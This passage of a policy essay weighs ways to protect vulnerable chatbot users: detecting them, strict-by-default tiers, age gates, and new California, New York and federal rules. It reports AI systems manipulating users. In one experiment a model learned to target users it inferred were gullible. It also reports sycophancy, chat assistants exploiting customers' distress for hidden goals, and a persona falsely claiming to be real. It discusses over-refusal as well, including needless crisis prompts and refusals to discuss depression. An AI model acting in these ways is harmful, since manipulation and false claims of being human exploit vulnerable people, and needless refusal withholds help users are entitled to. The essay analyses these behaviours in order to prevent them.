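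False alarms may do little harm if they only show the user a hotline number, but repeating them can make the warning less effective. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which warranted one. A teenager who has seen the same advice many times may no longer read it when they need it.

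### The case against detection

A detector of gullible users produces the information that a manipulator needs. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to target 2% of users because the notes it saw about them implied that they were gullible. A label that puts someone in the strict tier could act as a similar cue if training rewards approval. A stolen list of these labels would also help fraudsters, who would no longer have to search for rare victims.

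A developer can reduce this danger by making the detector a separate program that switches on stricter rules without passing the label to the chatbot, and by keeping ratings from the strict tier out of training. An auditor can then run the same conversation in both tiers and check that the strict version never manipulates more than the ordinary one. Without a detector, a chatbot may still recognize vulnerable users. ChatGPT could already recognize that it was talking to a 13-year-old, but that recognition didn't trigger the protections. The objection is most serious when a company trains on users' approval and stores lasting labels, and less serious when a flag expires with the conversation.

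Detection also invades privacy, because the system must examine everyone to find the few people at risk. Zhang and colleagues accept that inferring a sensitive trait from indirect language creates risks, and advise against using their detector alone to trigger high-stakes decisions. OpenAI writes in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that "we prioritize teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom" when they conflict. Adults whom its system wrongly classifies as minors can send a selfie or identity document to a verification company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days. OpenAI says it receives only a date of birth or an estimate of the person's age, and stops predicting the age of anyone who has verified it.

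That appeal works because a document can prove a person's age, whereas nobody has a document showing that they are not lonely or gullible. A person who disputes such a judgement would have to reveal more about their life, perhaps to the company that misjudged them. Users placed in a tier based on credulity therefore need a way to leave it without providing proof.

Labels can also stigmatise. An adult may find it humiliating to learn that a company considers them too suggestible for ordinary conversation. The developer could hide the label, but people can't contest a judgement they don't know about. Basing the tier on what is happening in the conversation reduces the stigma, since calling a conversation risky is less personal than calling someone a vulnerable user. Voluntary protection avoids the stigma almost entirely. OpenAI, for example, lets adults choose extra safety settings, so it doesn't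 have to detect who needs them. But people under harmful influence often don't recognise it. Most participants in Sabour and colleagues' trial described even the manipulative agents as helpful, so they would have had little reason to ask for protection from them.

The hardest objection to answer is that detection lags behind changes in people's moods. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only over time and that their signs can be subtle or spread across many messages. A delusion that grows over weeks may look like an interest in physics on the first day. By the time a detector can identify the delusion with confidence, the system may already have done much of the harm.

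Protection can also start too late or end too soon. The Youth AI Safety Institute held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen new teen accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and none of the parents' accounts received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked, though some of these had been linked for longer. In another case, a tester described three days without sleep and hearing voices, then wrote that it had been a joke. ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory, although it still recommended talking to an adult. A placement rule that lets people cancel a warning this easily will miss some of those who most need protection, but a rule that never lets them cancel will keep the warning in place for people who really were joking.

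### Strict unless the user opts out

A developer can avoid most of these objections by putting everyone in the strict tier and letting people opt out. *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) proposes a test for such policies: a policy is "asymmetrically paternalistic" if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little or no harm to everyone else. One example is enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. This helps those who would never get round to joining, while those who don't want the plan only have to fill in a form.

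Let p be the share of conversations with people who need the protection, B the average benefit in those conversations and C the average cost in the rest. Leaving aside the policy's running costs and its effect on company profits, which Camerer and colleagues also count, it does more good than harm if:

**p × B > (1 − p) × C**

If one conversation in 300 involves someone who needs protection, adding a reminder to every conversation is justified only if the benefit to that person is more than 299 times the annoyance of an unnecessary reminder. Preventing a suicide is worth far more than that.

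The strict default also has to do better than detection. With the invented detector, the strict tier helps in 90% of the conversations that need it and burdens 5% of the others. It is worth having if 0.9 × p × B is greater than 0.05 × (1 − p) × C. Extending it to everybody reaches the remaining 10% of those in need but also burdens the remaining 95% of other conversations, so it is an improvement only if 0.1 × p × B is greater than 0.95 × (1 − p) × C. The thresholds for B divided by C are:

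| Share of conversations that need protection | Use the detector if B/C is above | Protect everyone if B/C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 17 | 2,840 |
| 1 in 50 | 2.7 | 466 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.2 | 38 |

These thresholds do not account for the privacy harm from detection or the risk that someone misuses the labels, both of which favour protecting everyone. They also leave out the option for users to opt out, which reduces the burden on ordinary users but removes the benefit for any vulnerable user who takes it.

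A developer can decide separately whether to make each protection in the strict tier the default. Forbidding a chatbot to claim that it is human would take almost nothing away from most people and might have saved Wongbandue's life. Another good default is the rule that a user's opinion must not affect which facts the system reports, with an exception for replies that correct a particular mistake. Withholding the report of the sleep trial would be a poor default, because many people would lose useful information so that a few could avoid a modest overreaction. Many more protections would be worth making the default on a companionship app where one conversation in five needs protection than on a general-purpose assistant.

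There is little evidence about the real values of B and C. OpenAI uses safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise risk that builds up over time, and it found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between everyday replies with and without them. This suggests that the summaries do little to worsen ordinary chats, but the result comes from the company's own testing, and preferences are an unreliable measure. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic model, so a satisfaction survey would treat the loss of flattery as a drop in quality. The developer should instead measure whether ordinary users still get accurate, complete answers.

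A strict tier can also harm the people it is meant to protect. If it refuses to discuss depression, or replies only with a hotline number, it could deprive a person of help they would have used. In Heinz and colleagues' trial, people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved with the therapy chatbot, so a developer can't assume that less conversation is always safer for them.

OpenAI applies a limited version of the strict default by promising the teen version to anyone whose age is uncertain, while using age prediction to "treat adults like adults". Its incentives are mixed because it says it shows no advertisements to accounts it predicts to be under 18, so giving someone the teen version may cost it revenue. The teen version's rules are a real burden on an adult who wants romantic role-play, but that adult can leave by proving their age. A lonely adult who would be safer staying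 can leave just as easily, because an identity document doesn't show who needs the protection.

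## Can restricting who uses a system, and for what, cover the rest?

A deployment restriction limits who may use a system, for what, or with which features, whereas tiers keep everybody on the service and vary the protection. Developers and legislators tend to restrict deployment when they don't trust a system to treat certain people well.

### Making the "if" true

A manipulation guarantee limits a system's influence only on users in the covered class, H. If U is the set of people who use the system, the guarantee protects all of them only if everyone in U is also in H. A developer who can't enlarge H can try to restrict access so that U includes only people in H.

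Suppose, using invented figures, that a service would have 50 million users, 1 million of whom the guarantee doesn't cover, and that an access restriction keeps out 85% of that 1 million.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered people using the system | 1,000,000 | 150,000 |
| Uncovered people shut out | 0 | 850,000 |
| Share of users the guarantee covers | 98% | 99.7% |

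The 150,000 who get through use the system without any guarantee, and the 850,000 who are shut out lose any benefit they got from it. If one in 50 of those shut out would have come to harm, the gate protects 17,000 people and takes a service away from 833,000 who would have been fine. The gate will also turn away some covered users by mistake, and if that happens to 1% of the 49 million, another 490,000 people would be shut out.

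The system has not changed, but coverage rises from 98% to 99.7% because the 850,000 people shut out are no longer counted. A developer who advertises the higher figure should therefore print the number of people shut out next to it.

### People, features, subjects and settings

An age gate restricts who can use a system, but a developer can also restrict what the system does, what it discusses and the conditions of use. These restrictions differ in how much the operator has to know about the user.

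| Restriction on | Example | Does the operator need to identify the user? |
|---|---|---|
| People | No users under 18 | Yes |
| Features | No claims to be human, no memory of personal details | No, if the rule applies to everyone |
| Subjects | No medical diagnosis | No, but the system must recognise the subject |
| Setting: time | One hour per session | No, but the operator must link sessions to enforce a daily limit |
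| Setting: supervision | A parent controls the account | Yes, both the child and the parent |

Restrictions on features and subjects remove conversations from C, the set that the system permits, without changing U. A rule that a chatbot may never claim to be human protects even people whom no detector would have found. But as with other conduct-based specifications, a system can obey all such rules and still influence someone too much.

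Time limits are meant to stop influence from building up, but they may have to be very short to work. In the earlier example of drift, 46 replies were enough to make the user 99% certain. At one reply a minute, that would take 46 minutes, so a one-hour limit would not prevent it. The limit also doesn't undo the belief the user brings back the next day.

Restricting a product can sometimes replace an age check. According to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*, a California law called SB 867 bans companies for four years from making or selling toys with chatbots for children under 16. Nobody has to check who plays with the toy. Most other recent laws limit features only for children, so operators still need to know which users are children.

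### California: from known minors to everyone unless checked

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, gave companies little reason to find out their users' ages. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. The text of the law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires an operator to maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content for all users, and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator has other duties only to users it *knows* to be minors, so it owes none of these to a user whose age it never learns. It must tell known minors that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

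For adults, the law requires operators to disclose that a chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is. This resembles the reasonable consumer standard in advertising law. If a persona is obviously artificial to most people but fools someone with dementia, the operator owes that person no notice.

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named for Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) records that the law removes the duties that depended on knowing a user was a minor. Every operator must instead either determine users' ages by specified methods or give everyone the protections meant for children, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Most of the new duties apply from July 2027.

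Under those protections, a child's chatbot by default has no lasting memory of conversations (with some leeway from the age of 16), sends no push notifications, and stops after one hour at a stretch or two hours in a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or conscious, simulating romantic interest in a child, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering out of proportion to the context. Independent audits begin by 2029. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

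A bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 came closest to writing a conditional guarantee into law. It would have barred companion chatbots for anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as having sexual conversations or encouraging self-harm (CBS News, *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*). Children could have used a system only once something like a guarantee covered them. But "not foreseeably capable" is close to a worst-case standard. OpenAI's teen version of ChatGPT failed to offer a crisis resource in about a quarter of the test cases that warranted one, and recommending a hotline is easier than never encouraging self-harm in any conversation. The bill might therefore have amounted to a ban on companion chatbots for minors.

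### New York: restricted until proven adult

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) on 28 October 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lists 12 kinds of "unsafe AI companion features", such as suggesting that the chatbot is human, claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, offering personal opinions, flattering the user, and encouraging secrecy. The operator may provide these features only after using an acceptable age check to determine that the user is not a minor. An adult who hasn't been through a check also gets the restricted version.

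The operator can accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are 18 or older. It must offer more than one way to verify age, including one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. A violation can cost up to $25,000, and a court can order the operator to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

The law prohibits features that deceive minors about whether the chatbot is a machine, and its definition of deception includes outputs that tend to deceive "credulous and unthinking minors". This wording is almost the same as that of the 1944 ruling on Rejuvenescence Cream, and it revives the oldest standard in American advertising law. The clause protects minors however credulous they are, yet a useful chatbot can probably comply, because here too the chatbot only has to stop making a false claim.

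The other restrictions are less clear-cut. The law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, as The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) notes. The ban on claiming a professional relationship or a position of authority could affect a tutoring program that calls itself a tutor. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council of New York State warned that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

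The restriction on memory could work against safety. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or personal life that it acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This limits what a manipulative system can exploit, but the clause has no exception for safety. Read literally, it would stop a chatbot from considering that a teenager had mentioned suicide the day before.

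The law exempts chatbots that only do customer service and can't respond on other topics, so for them the restriction on subjects replaces the age check. That is reasonable if the danger is a simulated friendship, but Jiang and colleagues' experiment with company chat assistants found that most models would use a customer's distress or lack of money to promote a hidden goal. A chatbot limited to a few subjects can still manipulate customers in this way.

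### Congress

Congress considered several bills on minors online in 2026 and enacted none, according to the National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026). The GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 in April, after narrowing its age checks to companion chatbots (Newsmax, *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids*, 2026). The CHATBOT Act relies on parental consent and family accounts, and expressly does not require age checks. A child who lies about their age would largely escape its protections, according to Nhando's *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (2026).

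The House passed a third bill, the KIDS Act, in June. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that the bill's chatbot provisions apply to users whom a company knows, or should have known, to be minors. "Should have known" probably covers what a reasonably diligent company would have found out, so a company couldn't escape its duties just by not asking users their age.

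What happens to a user whose age nobody has established is the clearest difference between these laws and bills:

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | A user of unknown age gets |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Law; SB 1119 deletes its duties to known minors | The adult version |
| SB 1119 (California) | Signed; most duties start in July 2027 | An age check or the child protections |
| S. 9051-B (New York) | Signed; starts in January 2027 | The restricted version |
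| GUARD Act | Approved by a Senate committee | No companion chatbot until they prove they are an adult |
| CHATBOT Act | Not enacted | The adult version |
| KIDS Act | Passed by the House | The adult version, unless the company should have known they were a minor |

Each of these bills will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes in January. Courts may also limit what a legislature can require. The Supreme Court has upheld age checks for websites with a lot of sexual material harmful to minors. The Congressional Research Service notes that, outside that area, some courts have applied a much stricter test to limits on minors' access to online platforms and struck them down.

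### Evasion and displacement

In October 2025 Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chat time to two hours a day at first, and then to less. It also promised new age checks. The ban covered only open-ended chat, so minors could keep their accounts and use other features.

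In January 2026 the company settled with Megan Garcia, the Florida mother who had sued over her 14-year-old son's death. It filed for bankruptcy in October. In December it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that minors' accounts would not transfer. Whether the ban protected anyone depends on how many minors got past the age checks and where the others went.

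Direct evidence on either point is scarce. According to Nhando, the minors in the lawsuits against chatbot companies allegedly gained access by misstating their age. Those cases involved older, weaker age checks, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of ChatGPT's age prediction gives little reassurance about newer ones. An opinion article in Fair Observer cites Australia's social media ban as evidence that bans are unlikely to work, but gives no figures. It also mentions a survey in which 31% of teenagers found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real friends, which gives many teenagers a reason to look for a way around age restrictions.

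The people who get past a gate are unlikely to be a random sample. Someone who borrows a parent's identity document to get past it may be more attached to the chatbot than someone who gives up. In the invented example, the gate stops 85% of uncovered people. If those who evade it face the same risk as the rest, it prevents 85% of the harm on the service. If their risk is three times as high, it prevents 65%, and if their risk is five times as high, it prevents 53%.

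Some of those who are stopped will go elsewhere. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), by an advocacy group, warns that teenagers may drift towards chatbots with fewer safeguards, and points to the popularity of apps for romantic and sexual role-play. Their popularity is consistent with displacement but doesn't prove it, because teenagers might use these apps whatever the large companies did. Still, it's easy to work out how much displacement would cancel the benefit. Let m be the share of excluded people who move to another system, and s how many times as harmful that system is to them. Excluding them reduces total harm only if:

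**m × s < 1**

Suppose everyone initially faced the same risk, and 40% of the 850,000 people turned away by the gate move to a system three times as harmful. Total harm to the million uncovered people would then be 17% higher than with no gate, but a company that measured only its own service would record an 85% reduction in harm.

One argument for restricting features rather than excluding people is that a teenager who loses the romantic persona but keeps the homework help has less reason to leave than one who loses everything. Teenagers who wanted only the persona may leave under either rule, and they are probably the most at risk.

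### Parents or a duty of care

Some critics think age gates are the wrong tool. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are reusing flawed rules from social media. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors and legal time limits, arguing that they cut children off from useful tools, inconvenience adults and force companies to collect more personal data. Ambrose recommends better parental controls and a "child flag" that a parent would set once on each device. Websites and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag.

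The flag would avoid most of the loss of privacy, because adults wouldn't have to prove anything. California already has a similar mechanism, under which apps must request a user's age bracket from the operating system or app store. But an optional flag protects only children whose parents set it, and the parents of the children in most danger may not know there is anything to set. Garcia testified that she had thought her son was using "something like a video game".

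Ambrose also advises policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", but the evidence doesn't support ignoring it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy affected people regardless of their personality or background. Parental controls would not protect adults from it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care. Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their chatbots for safety, and publish the results. Families could sue a company that failed to do so. This effect-based specification would cover harmful designs that no legislator had thought to list, and would require companies to act on what they already know. Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, some with over 90% confidence, and that the company neither ended a session nor told his parents.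 OpenAI contends that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Nhando points out that neither the GUARD Act nor the CHATBOT Act would require a company to act on even one such flag.

Congress is divided over whether to impose a duty of care on online platforms. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act includes one, but the House left it out of its own version. Senator Rand Paul objected when supporters tried to pass the Senate bill quickly in September, arguing that companies would suppress lawful material to avoid liability, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. The equivalent for chatbots would be a system that refuses to discuss depression because refusing is legally safer. A duty of care could guard against this only if courts also treated unhelpful refusals as a failure of care.

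### Adults whom no gate can find

The duty of care its supporters propose protects minors, as do most of the restrictions in the new laws. Age is unusually easy to regulate because everybody has a date of birth, most people can prove it, and anyone excluded for being too young will eventually qualify. There is no similar proof of loneliness, despair or early dementia, and no set date when they end.

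The closest thing to a credential that identifies credulous users is a diagnosis or a court's finding that someone can't manage their own affairs. Both tend to come late, and neither covers loneliness. Thongbue Wongbandue, the New Jersey retiree, died while his family was still waiting for a dementia screening. At 76, he would have passed any age check, and New York's new law lets operators switch on a persona that claims to be human for users who pass one.

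Excluding such people might also be unlawful. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act bars businesses that serve the public from discriminating against disabled customers, although courts disagree about how it applies to services that exist only online. A company that turned away everyone with depression would risk a lawsuit, and a law requiring it to do so would face objections based on adults' constitutional right to receive speech. Exclusion could also cut people off from help, as Heinz and colleagues' trial suggests. Problem gamblers can ask casinos to refuse them, and chatbot users could have a similar option, but it would help only those who recognise they have a problem.

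Care homes and clinics could protect some impaired adults without the system having to screen its users. They already know their patients and could choose which features each of them uses. For children, California requires operators to prevent chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat illness, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical product. The same rule for adults would move the riskiest medical uses into a setting with some oversight, but it wouldn't help someone who lives alone and just wants company.

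For most vulnerable adults, the remaining option is to restrict features and subjects for everyone. *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*, from Governor Kathy Hochul's office, describes an earlier New York law, in force since November 2025, that does this without requiring users to prove anything. Companion chatbots must refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and must state that they aren't human at the start of a session and every three hours.

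These measures would probably not have saved Wongbandue, who wasn't suicidal and whose short exchange had opened with a notice. He needed a truthful answer when he asked whether "Big sis Billie" was real. A law could require that answer for every user and still let adults enjoy fiction, by letting characters stay in role until someone sincerely asks whether they are real. The system would have to recognise a sincere question, which is hard, but it wouldn't have to recognise a vulnerable person. The rule would do much less for a despairing man who knows he is talking to a program, and whose program agrees with everything he says.
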